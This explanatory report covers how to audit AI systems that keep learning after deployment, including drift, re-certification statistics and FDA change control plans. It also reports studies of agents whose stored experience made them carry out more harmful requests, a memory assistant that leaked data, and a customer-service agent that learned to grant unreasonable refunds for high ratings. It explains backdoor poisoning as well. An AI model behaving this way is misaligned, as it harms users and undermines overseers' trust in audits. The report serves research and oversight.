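# Auditing AI systems that keep learning after deployment

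## Why can an audit stop being valid when a system keeps learning?

In an audit of an AI system, its maker or an outside body examines it against stated requirements. Auditors may read design documents and training records, but much of their evidence comes from running the system on test inputs and comparing its outputs with the right answers. Buyers, regulators and users then rely on the result, sometimes for years, assuming that the system still behaves as it did when the auditors tested it.

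Whether an audit stops being valid depends partly on what happens to the model after release. A locked model does not change in use, so it treats the same input the same way until the maker releases a new version. With periodic retraining, the maker gathers fresh data, trains a successor every few weeks or months and swaps it in. The model does not change between swaps. In online learning, the training algorithm adjusts the model after each new data point in a stream. Continual learning is a broader term for any learning after the first training, whether at every data point or in periodic retraining, that aims to keep what the model learned before.

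It also matters whether a change affects every copy of a product or only one. When a maker sends the same update to every copy, an auditor still has one system to examine, even if it differs from last year's. But each copy can also adapt to the hospital, factory or person it serves. A thousand hospitals may then be running a thousand different models within months, all under a certificate based on tests of the original model.

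### The gap between the test and the use

Suppose the requirement is an upper limit, ε, on the error rate. On the day of the test the auditor shows that

error(model₀, data₀) ≤ ε

where model₀ is the model as it stood that day and data₀ is the kind of data it met at the time. The user needs more than this:

error(modelₜ, dataₜ) ≤ ε, for every later time t.

"Error" can mean any countable failure, such as missed tumours or harmful requests that an agent carries out. Where copies of the system learn locally, the second line has to hold for each site separately, because a low average error can hide a high error at one clinic.

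A locked model can break the second condition without changing, because of drift, which is a change over time in the data a system receives or in the relation between the data and the right answer. For example, if a hospital uses a locked model to look for pneumonia on chest X-rays and buys a new scanner with different contrast, the images change. If a new disease appears that looks like an old one, the images may stay the same while the correct reading of them changes. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, lists data drift among the risks of AI-enabled devices, with shifts in patient demographics as an example. It also lists changes in third-party, general-purpose models that a manufacturer has built into a device. Such changes can alter the device even if the manufacturer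 has locked its own software.

Learning adds a second source of change. A little algebra separates it from drift:

error(modelₜ, dataₜ) − error(model₀, data₀)
= [error(model₀, dataₜ) − error(model₀, data₀)]
+ [error(modelₜ, dataₜ) − error(model₀, dataₜ)]

The first bracket is the effect of drift on the model the auditor tested. The second is the effect of everything the model has learned since, which is zero for a locked model. Developers add learning to make the second bracket negative, so that it cancels the first. Suppose the error limit is 5 percent, the audited error is 4 percent, and drift would raise the error of an unchanged model to 9 percent. A model that adapts well might return to 4 percent, while one that learns the wrong thing might reach 12 percent. The auditor's figure of 4 percent was correct in all three cases, but the user can't tell from it which case applies.

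### What the 2021 whitepaper says about drift

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the research institute Fraunhofer HHI and the TÜV Association, which represents the country's technical inspection companies, discussed this problem at a one-day workshop in Berlin and online on 6 October 2020. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) is a whitepaper based on the workshop's talks and discussions. In its announcement of 6 May 2021, Fraunhofer HHI described the paper as a roadmap for examining AI models over their entire life cycle.

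The whitepaper's main figure divides that life cycle into five phases: planning, data, training, evaluation and operation. According to the caption, retraining or online learning may run alongside operation, "leading to the question when and how frequently evaluation should take place". This is the question of re-certification, which means assessing a system again after it has already passed an assessment. The whitepaper doesn't specify how often re-certification should happen or what should trigger it.

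Berghoff and colleagues treat drift as normal. They write that neural networks depend on the assumption that training data represent future data, and that this assumption eventually fails unless the task is very limited. An online learning system encounters the change as it happens, so its algorithm must continually select which information is still relevant to current and future predictions and which to discard.

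Poisoning and missing labels make this harder. In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants corrupt data for the model to learn from. The whitepaper considers backdoors the most serious form of poisoning for deep networks. A model with a backdoor works normally except on inputs that contain the attacker's trigger, and testers have great difficulty finding the backdoor afterwards. The whitepaper suggests defences such as security screening of developers and restricted access to data storage, which make sense when training happens in one building before the audit. But if the model keeps training on data from outside, attackers can still poison it after the audit. Labels are a problem because the right answer often arrives late or never. A biopsy may confirm or refute a diagnosis weeks after the model made it, and if a patient gets no biopsy, nobody may find out whether the diagnosis was right.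 Without the right answer, the model lacks a signal to learn from and an auditor can't measure error(modelₜ, dataₜ).

The underlying problem is a conflict between plasticity, the ability to take in new information, and stability, the ability to keep old knowledge that is still relevant. A very stable model stays close to the one that passed the audit, but drift makes it less accurate. A very plastic model keeps up with the present but may lose abilities that the auditor checked. Researchers have shown that, for simple models, an algorithm can balance the two well and perform strongly under drift. The whitepaper does not claim this for complex models.

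Could mathematics take the place of repeated testing? For most classical methods of machine learning, statistical theory gives strong guarantees under standard assumptions. For online learning under drift, Berghoff and colleagues write, guarantees need "very strong assumptions". A textbook inequality gives an idea of how strong. If each answer counts as simply right or wrong, then

error(model₀, dataₜ) ≤ error(model₀, data₀) + d(data₀, dataₜ)

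where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and the new data give to any single event. An auditor who found 4 percent against a limit of 5 can use this to vouch for the future only if d never exceeds one percentage point. Nobody can measure that on the day of the audit; someone has to assume it. And the inequality deals only with the first bracket, drift. A guarantee for a learning model needs further assumptions about how the learning rule responds to whatever data arrive.

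One trade-off in the whitepaper is that keeping a system's characteristics constant under drift takes frequent retraining and testing, which raises costs.

The paper proposes several remedies. A model can reject inputs that lie far from its known data and on which its certainty is low, for example by passing them to a person. This also works in online learning, though recognising such inputs can itself be hard, and a model that meets more unfamiliar cases will presumably reject more of them. Drift detection helps developers judge what online adaptation is doing, but in 2021 the paper could point only to early techniques, and a detector signals drift without correcting it. Transfer learning adapts an existing model to a related task with far fewer data points than training from scratch. Guarantees on the result again need either a lot of data or strong assumptions about what can change. Such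 assumptions may hold for a prosthetic limb whose sensors have shifted slightly, the paper's example, but that is a much milder change than a new disease. Finally, the paper recommends ensembles, which combine several models, and non-parametric methods, whose complexity is not fixed beforehand. Both suit drifting data because the right model size may change over time. Here too, the evidence for a good balance of plasticity and stability comes from models of low complexity.

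A second whitepaper, from a workshop in October 2021, has no section on online learning or drift. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) introduced a "Certification Readiness Matrix", which scores how auditable aspects such as security, robustness and traceability are in each phase of the life cycle and in the system's surroundings, from 0 (not auditable) to 10 (fully auditable). Berghoff and colleagues set the scores by intuition and warned readers not to overrate them. They meant to update the matrix as audit methods improve, which would track the progress of auditing in general but would not show whether last year's audit of a particular system still holds. The most relevant parts of the paper cover two talks, one on federated learning, where many parties train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates and one of them may be hostile, and one on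 managing AI development, where retraining and version control appear as marks of a mature organisation.

### Agents that change while their weights stay fixed

Both whitepapers deal with learning that changes a model's parameters, or weights. Many agents built on large language models now learn by storing notes instead. After completing a task, the agent writes a note about what worked and retrieves it when a similar task comes up. The weights don't change, so the model is locked by the usual definition.

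In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects safety. They let agents build up experience only on harmless tasks, such as ordinary web navigation, and then gave them harmful requests from separate benchmarks. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an agent carries out. Stored experience lengthens the prompt, and long prompts alone can change a model's behaviour, so as a control they removed the experience and padded the instructions to the same length. The table gives the rates, in percent, on a benchmark of harmful browser tasks.

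| Model | Before learning | With stored experience | Padded prompt, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Every model moved in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than a five-point rise like Claude's would be alone. The padded prompt, by contrast, added at most three points. The rates stayed high as the agents kept working, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. When Zhao and colleagues read through cases that had flipped from safe to unsafe, they found that the notes mostly recorded how to get things done, since harmless tasks give an agent almost no practice in declining.

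The test requests were the same before and after, so drift cannot explain the rise. The rise belongs in the second bracket of the formula even though no weight changed, so "model" in the formula has to mean the whole system. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) divides an agent's state into four parts: model parameters, memory and context, tools and skills, and workflow. An auditor who only confirms that the weights file is identical to last year's has checked the parameters but not the other three parts.

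In deployment, a system's memory and its inputs change together, so their effects are easy to confuse. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron as the company approached collapse. Violations accumulated, but they also accumulated for a version with no memory, because the messages were growing more sensitive. To separate these effects, the researchers froze the memory at successive points and ran the same test inputs against each frozen copy. On simulated mail from a medical practice and a university registrar, the rate of violations caused by memory generally rose as memory grew. It reached roughly 30 to 50 percent for designs that search widely through old material, and often stayed between 10 and 20 percent for one that keeps only recent items. Those rates are too high to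 take literally, because the researchers had picked inputs likely to cause violations, and human annotators rejected about half of the cases that the automated judge attributed to memory. The upward trend is more believable, since it also appeared on randomly chosen inputs and in a separate test on coding assistants, which needed no judge because a violation meant that a planted password appeared in the output.

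More recent models have the same weakness. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 to compare agents that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with otherwise identical agents that could not. The learning agents committed 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts, and the fixed agents committed 833. The test procedure rewrites tasks to find cases where only the learning agent fails, so the gap is a poor guide to failure rates in everyday use. In one failure, an agent built itself a tool that hid sensitive details only if the user switched that option on. In the sequences that the search settled on, the learning agents also completed more tasks than the fixed ones (47.2 percent against 35.7 percent), so a developer who tracked only task completion would have seen the product improving.

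The 2021 whitepaper left open when and how often to evaluate, and the answer depends partly on how fast such a change arrives. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This was one simulation with ten test queries, so the exact round isn't meaningful, but an auditor who tested the agent at round 50 would have found no warning of the collapse.

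In these systems, the old conflict between plasticity and stability becomes a choice about what to store. When Zhao and colleagues let agents keep records of refusals as well as of completed tasks, the agents behaved more safely but also began to refuse harmless requests. Compressing memory saves space but can lose important information. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a measurement by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60 percent of stored facts and silently dropped constraints on behaviour. Developers can also screen each self-update before the agent adopts it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which adding safeguards to this screening halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5 percent. The safeguards made the screening more cautious but no better at telling good updates from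 bad ones, since its verdicts agreed with later results on unseen tasks only about 56 percent of the time with or without them.

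## What can an auditor test if the model will change?

An auditor who expects a model to change can recertify it on a schedule, recertify it when a defined event occurs, or certify the update procedure and keep checking its results. These options differ in cost and in how long a bad update can stay in use unnoticed.

### Repeating the certification

*Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* (Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel), a whitepaper from the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, recommends repeating audits at regular intervals, as with car inspections, for systems that keep learning, especially in critical uses. The intervals could grow longer if the system shows no irregularities, or if its maker can prove that learning cannot make it less safe. The auditor would keep a frozen copy of an old version and compare it with the current one to see what has changed.

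If a maker retrains a model every month, a yearly inspection examines only one version in twelve. Heesen and colleagues suggest saving money by making re-certification less thorough than the first audit and perhaps accepting the manufacturer's own benchmarks. That saving is doubtful for a learning system, because no outsider has yet examined what the system has learned since the first audit.

Heesen and colleagues would require a new assessment after a recall, and they note that a structural update also makes the timing easier to set. If a maker replaces one component, such as a car's lane-keeping assistant, the auditor might re-certify only that part, although the new part can disrupt the others. Gradual learning provides no clear date for reassessment, so someone has to define a trigger, either a measured drop in performance or a drift alarm, and then keep measuring. Each reassessment also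 takes time and money. Heesen and colleagues observe that makers of conventional software already skip some improvements because certifying them is too expensive.

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit catalogue of the certifier TÜV Austria, which its auditors have used on several AI systems in production. The central evidence is a statistical test on independent, randomly drawn cases, and its result holds only for the exact parameters that the auditors tested. A maker who retrains or otherwise changes the model without authorisation generally loses the certificate. A carefully refined model should be able to keep its certificate if the new version passes the same assessments as the old one, with a correction for repeated testing, but the paper describes this part of the scheme as ongoing research.

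### Certifying the update procedure

The remaining option is to certify how the maker produces updates. A sound procedure can still produce a bad model, so someone also has to check the results. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) proposes automating those checks and divides the work among three parties. The company under audit defines its quality requirements and sets up the measurements. An auditor verifies this set-up and evaluates the evidence. A certification body issues or revokes the certificate and keeps a registry where customers can look up its current status.

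People set up the audit by hand, and software does most of the rest. After every training cycle, the company's system sends measurements to the auditor, whose software compares them with agreed limits. In one example, a company promises that at least 95 percent of its customer records will be complete and correctly formatted. Its software sends the auditor the number of correct records and the total, and the auditor divides the first by the second. If the result is below 95 percent, the company can lose its certificate.

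Since the evidence comes from the company's own computers, the auditor takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the measuring code and its configuration. The model may change without a new manual audit, but if the company changes the measurements or the scope of the certificate, the auditor must verify the set-up again.

This shortens the wait between checks, but only for properties that software can measure. The 95 percent rule would accept a correctly formatted address even if the customer had never lived there. The company also has to connect each of its development tools to the auditor's interface, and Knoblauch and Großmann expect a heavy burden when training is spread over many parties. By 2023 they had piloted the approach for cloud security at two banking services, but had only a technical demonstration for machine learning.

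### One update, step by step

Whichever option an auditor chooses, someone has to decide whether a particular new version is good enough. A typical update test runs as follows.

1. The developer freezes a candidate version, including any stored notes and tools.
2. The tester draws cases at random from the population that the product is meant to serve, obtains the right answers, and keeps the cases away from the developers.
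3. Before seeing any results, the tester fixes the acceptance limits: a minimum for all cases together, a minimum for each important subgroup, and the largest permitted loss against earlier versions.
4. The tester runs the candidate and checks whether it meets the limits by more than luck would explain.
5. If it passes, the maker releases it and monitors its performance in use.
6. The maker keeps the previous version ready and returns to it if monitoring shows a breach.

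Splitting data at random may not keep the test cases separate from the training data. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector whose developers randomly split 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. X-rays from the same patients ended up in both the training and test sets, so the model could recognise those patients. When the developers later split the data by patient, the measured performance fell.

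The allowance for luck depends on the number of cases. In an example from the TÜV Austria catalogue, a model must be more than 90 percent accurate, and it gets 94 percent of the test cases right. With 100 cases, a model that was only 90 percent accurate would do at least that well 11.7 percent of the time, so the model fails the test at the usual 5 percent level. With 200 cases, that chance falls to 3.2 percent, and the model passes. Testing subgroups separately therefore requires more cases. If only 50 of the cases come from one clinic, the model must get 49 of them right to pass the same test there.

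### Small losses that add up

Suppose a model finds 92 percent of tumours (its sensitivity), and an update passes if it loses no more than one percentage point compared with the previous version. If every update loses the full point, the tenth still passes at 82 percent, and the product misses 18 tumours in a hundred instead of 8. If the tester compares each update with the original model instead, no update below 91 percent passes.

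Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates it for software that sorts patients into two classes. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than five points of sensitivity or of specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) and improved at least one of them. In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated, so every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Under a rule that compared each candidate only with the last approved model, both measures fell well below their starting values. Two stricter rules, which compared candidates with every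 previously approved model and limited the rate of bad approvals, controlled the decline.

Comparing candidates only with the original model can let later gains slip away. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds, then switched between worsening and improving every ten rounds. Here the comparison with the original did worst, performing much like approving everything, because once the product had become much better than the original, a candidate could lose most of that gain and still pass. The comparison with the last approved model, which had failed in the first simulation, gave the best average performance. Comparing with the original therefore helps keep a product from becoming worse than it was at the start, but a tester who wants to keep later gains must also compare candidates with later versions.

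### Many chances to pass

Luck adds up as well. If a maker submits 20 unacceptable updates and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

Successive versions of a model usually resemble each other, so their results are not independent and the real figure may be lower, though it can still be far above 5 percent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 updates, each must pass at the 0.25 percent level, which holds the total risk to about 5 percent. The correction also makes good updates fail more often. With 200 test cases and a 90 percent accuracy requirement, an update needs 188 right answers without the correction and 192 with it. A model whose true accuracy is 95 percent would reach 188 about 80 percent of the time, but 192 only about 33 percent.

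Schweighofer and colleagues suggest two methods that suit a series of updates better. In fixed-sequence testing, the auditor tests updates in order, each at the full 5 percent level, but can't approve any more after the first failure. The fallback procedure divides the 5 percent among the updates in advance, for example 1 percent each for five planned updates. When an update passes, the auditor adds its level to the next one's, so if the first passes, the second is tested at 2 percent. When an update fails, its level is lost and the next is tested at 1 percent.

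Reusing test cases adds another problem, because the developer learns something about them from each result, even a bare yes or no. A developer who keeps the changes that passed and drops those that failed gradually fits the model to the chance features of that sample. After 15 yes-or-no answers, the developer could have followed any of thousands of different paths, and a plain Bonferroni correction has to account for all of them.

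Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, used a simulation with 100 test cases to measure the damage from reusing test data. They began with the best possible model, so that every change was unacceptable, and let a simulated developer try 50 changes, going further in any direction that passed the test. When they tested each change at the 10 percent level without correcting for reuse, at least one bad change passed in 75 percent of the runs. On the test data, the model appeared to gain at least 0.02 in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the methods that corrected for reuse kept the risk of approving a bad change to 10 percent.

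The choice of correction matters when most updates are good. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and 15 tests, the plain Bonferroni method approved two updates on average and ended with an AUC of 0.75. The best method approved 5.5 on average and reached 0.80. It passed on unused allowance, as the fallback procedure does, and also required the developer to specify in advance exactly how the model would be updated. The closer the actual updates stayed to that plan, the smaller the correction they needed. The methods ranked in the same order, with smaller differences, on real intensive-care records, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead.

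### AEGIS: the rules put together

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, combine many of these checks in one system for medical AI. They designed it partly to support the plans through which the US Food and Drug Administration reviews future changes in advance. For each update, the system gives a verdict on the candidate version and separately determines whether to raise an alarm about the version already in use.

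Their main trial used a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and records of 20,336 patients from one hospital. They set aside 4,067 patients as a fixed test set. The system applies its rules in this order:

- It rejects a candidate with a sensitivity below 0.65.
- It sends a candidate to clinicians for review if sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model.
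- It approves a candidate on condition of closer monitoring if between 30 and 70 percent of 34 monitored input features have shifted. This share is the drift score.
- It approves everything else.

Afdideh and colleagues designed the later rounds to trigger particular decisions. The alarm goes off if the released model does badly on the newest patients or if the drift score exceeds 0.90.

| Round | New data | Candidate's sensitivity | Drift score | Verdict on candidate | Alarm |
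|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 0.72–0.75 | 0.00 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.81 | 0.41 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Same hospital | 0.70 | 0.00 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 0.70 | 1.00 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Same hospital | 0.82 | 0.03 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted labels and values | 0.43 | 1.00 | Reject | Yes |

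The candidate in round 8 was approved, although by the listed rules it should have gone to clinical review. Its sensitivity was 0.697, which was 0.026 below the first model's 0.723 and slightly below its predecessor's 0.702, and the predecessor had been sent to review for that result. Afdideh and colleagues attribute the approval to a "gold-standard deferral" connected with the alarm, but the listed rules do not mention such a deferral. The drift rule did not stop the candidate because it covers moderate drift, and the score of 1.00 was above its range.

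The sepsis trial also shows the limits of returning to a previous version. The system added every batch to the training data whether or not it accepted the resulting model, so the 25,000 corrupted records stayed there even after it rejected the model they produced. Going back to the old model would protect patients in the short term, but the next retraining would use the same corrupted records.

A second trial, on outlining brain tumours in scans, used real differences between groups of patients. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 by how well its outlines overlapped with an expert's on a fixed set of 200 patients who had already had treatment. AEGIS rejected the first two candidates and approved the next five, the last of them at 0.742. It then rejected five in a row, with scores from 0.723 down to 0.698, because each had to match the best released version. By then the training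 data included more and more scans from before surgery, and the candidates' scores on incoming batches of such scans were mostly rising. The fixed test set contained no scans from before surgery, so it could not measure this improvement. Some of the rejections may also have been due to chance. Scores varied so much between patients that an average over 200 of them has a standard error of about 0.02, roughly the gap between the released model and the first rejected one. AEGIS compared the averages directly, without allowing for chance or correcting for repeated use of the same test patients.

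The test of the drift detector was fairer because it used unaltered data from two hospitals. The detector raised no false alarms on batches from the first hospital. At the chosen threshold, it flagged every batch of 500 patients from the second hospital, but only 11 percent of batches of 200 and none of the batches of 100.

### Late labels and constant updates

All of these tests need correct answers, and AEGIS assumes that experts supply them. For some products, the answers take years to arrive. Feng and colleagues (2019) discuss a blood test for cancer whose maker judges it by whether a doctor diagnoses the disease within 30 months. If the maker retrained the model monthly, it could release 30 versions before the results for the first month's patients were complete. Some answers might never be available, because a test result changes what patients and doctors do next.

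When labels are unavailable, Schweighofer and colleagues recommend monitoring the inputs and, if they shift, checking the model on a small, freshly labelled sample. This helps with a new scanner, provided that someone can label the sample, but not with a new disease that looks like an old one, because the inputs don't shift and so don't prompt the check. Corrections for repeated testing are also limited when data change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that existing methods for testing a series of updates control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same.

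Testing every version becomes impractical when a model updates very often. If a model learns from every patient and a test needs 200 new patients, the model will have changed 200 times before the test is complete. A stored test set removes the wait, but repeated testing is still a problem. If 10,000 versions share a 5 percent error allowance, a candidate needs 197 right answers out of 200 to pass, and a model with a true accuracy of 95 percent would pass less than 1 percent of the time. The maker can bundle the changes into fewer releases and test each one, but the product then loses the rapid adaptation that online learning was meant to provide.

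## How does the FDA approve changes before they are made?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. Manufacturers usually have to apply again before making a significant change. Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, and a significant change needs a new 510(k). High-risk devices need premarket approval, and later changes to them need supplements. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counts 53,315 supplements for 1,678 approved devices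 of all kinds by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device. Under these rules, a manufacturer that retrained a model every month could have to submit twelve applications a year.

When a manufacturer submits a device to the FDA, it can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that states which changes it intends to make later and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises both the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A PCCP resembles certifying the update procedure more than it resembles an auditor's other options.

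### From discussion paper to law

The FDA introduced the idea of approving changes in advance in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave it an explicit legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change that is consistent with an authorised plan needs no new supplement or 510(k). The section applies to all devices, with or without AI.

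In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published five guiding principles for such plans, meant to keep devices safe and effective throughout their life cycle. The FDA's 2019 paper had already drawn on risk categories for medical software from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF).

The FDA (2024), in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, detailed what a plan for an AI device should contain. The current version dates from 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). The revision seems to have left the method unchanged. An industry newsletter, The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), reported only that the agency had removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary of the new version,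 describes the same three-part plan, decision chart and six scenarios as the 2024 text. The FDA's recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer can face legal action if it doesn't follow its authorised plan.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and names three suitable types: better performance through retraining on the same kind of input, compatibility with new sources of input such as another make of scanner, and use in a particular group within the patient population the device already serves. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every copy will receive the same update. If copies will adapt to individual hospitals or patients,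 the manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify that. No change may take the device outside its intended use.

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out the method for each change under four headings.

- **Data.** The manufacturer describes how it will collect and label new cases, and how it will keep the test cases away from the developers. Test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data.
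- **Retraining.** It identifies which parts of the model may change and what will prompt retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or a measured drift.
- **Performance evaluation.** It fixes the measures, statistical tests and acceptance limits in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest modified version, which guards against gradual deterioration over many updates.
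- **Update procedures.** It explains how it will install the update, inform users, revise the label and monitor the device in use. The FDA also asks whether there will be criteria for going back to an earlier version.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Two updates that are harmless separately might cause problems together, for instance if one alters the images a model receives and the other retrains the model on older images.

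### One change, followed through the decision chart

Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer judges for itself whether a change falls under it. The decision chart starts with whether the plan lists the change and whether the manufacturer has made it using the protocol's methods and within the protocol's performance limits. If both are true, the manufacturer documents the change and can release it without a new submission.

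One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care. It reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model so that it raises fewer false alarms. The retrained model's sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

The FDA doesn't specify the numbers, so suppose the original model catches 90 percent of episodes and the margin is 3 points. The manufacturer must then show, allowing for chance, that the retrained model catches more than 87 percent. At the usual 5 percent significance level, catching 180 of 200 test episodes would not be enough, but catching 360 of 400 would. In the FDA's first scenario, the retrained model meets the sensitivity requirement and raises significantly fewer false alarms. The manufacturer then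 updates the label, informs users and releases the new version.

If the retrained model catches only 85 percent, it has missed the limit, even though the plan lists the change. The FDA expects the protocol to commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and not making the change. The manufacturer may, however, test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will stop developers from learning too much about reused test data, but it doesn't prescribe a correction. A manufacturer that wanted to release the 85 percent model anyway would probably need a new submission, since a plan contains only changes that would generally have needed one without the plan.

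In the FDA's second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model, finds that it can now predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this ability. The plan doesn't list such a claim or include a method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to make a new submission. Unlisted changes in general fall under the ordinary rules for device modifications, and some of them need no submission.

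A manufacturer generally also needs a new submission to change the plan itself, for example to widen the margin from 3 points to 5. For a device on the 510(k) route, the FDA may accept a "special 510(k)", which is for changes to a manufacturer's own device. If a manufacturer departs from its plan and sells the device, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek to have it seized or seek an injunction.

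The FDA does not review the results of each update before release. The manufacturer produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it in its own records. When it later applies for a different change, it summarises the updates it has made, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. The continuous auditing scheme that Knoblauch and Großmann proposed would have sent measurements to an outside auditor after every training cycle. A PCCP relies more on the manufacturer, which checks the results itself using a method the FDA has reviewed.

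Section 515C limits how far an unreviewed update can influence other products. A competitor that uses the device for comparison in a 510(k) must use the version from before any changes under the plan. The updated version can serve as the comparison only after it has passed its own new 510(k).

### Updates without a person in the loop

The FDA's guidance also covers devices that update automatically, a process the agency calls "continuous learning". The FDA will consider plans for such devices, but notes that automatic updates add complexity and suggests that manufacturers limit what they can change. For example, a manufacturer might let the software adjust an alarm threshold between two fixed values but not alter the model behind it. Agency staff confirmed at a January 2025 webinar, recorded in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), that the guidance applies to continuously learning devices,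 and strongly encouraged manufacturers to discuss such plans with the agency before applying.

No public authorisation is known to cover automatic learning. The trade publication Healthcare Dive, reporting on the December 2024 guidance, described the AI devices then on the market as locked. A device with a PCCP can still be locked, because the manufacturer can update it by releasing new versions, each of which stays fixed until the next replaces it.

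Much of the guidance is also written for devices that have distinct versions. Each version has to pass its tests, the label has to describe the version in use, and if the device carries a unique device identifier, each new version needs a new one. The manufacturer of a device that learned from every patient would have to automate these steps or persuade the FDA that small adjustments within agreed limits do not create a new version. The guidance doesn't explain how either would work.

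### How many devices have a plan

Plans are optional, and few manufacturers have used them. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 (5.4 percent) had a plan. The first plan dated from the third quarter of 2023. Dabek and colleagues called the low figure a possible missed opportunity and said that the barriers were still unidentified. Some manufacturers may have no significant changes in mind when they apply. A manufacturer can also add a plan to a device already on the market, but generally has to make a new submission.

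Use of these plans does seem to be growing. Carvalho and colleagues counted only 15 AI devices with plans by the end of 2024, which suggests that most of the 43 arrived in 2025, if the two teams counted in the same way. A 2026 preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, covers FDA records up to April 2026 and identifies 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Those 34 are about 4 percent of the 870 radiology AI devices on the FDA's list, but the list includes devices from before plans existed, so the share among new devices must be higher.

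Outsiders often can't tell what a plan permits. Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements in the public information about each plan:

| Element | Share of plans that reported it publicly |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The radiology preprint used a stricter measure, an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance. The plans averaged 5 points, with scores from 0 to 8. For 9 of the 34 devices, the FDA's database didn't match the device's summary, and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or gave a drift threshold for retraining.

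The plans themselves may still contain such thresholds. The FDA lets manufacturers withhold trade secrets, and it recommends that public summaries describe planned changes, tests, performance requirements and notices to users. Its list does not include monitoring, so a hospital that buys the device may not know how much drift the manufacturer will tolerate before acting. Congress has asked the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after release, according to the Congressional Research Service.

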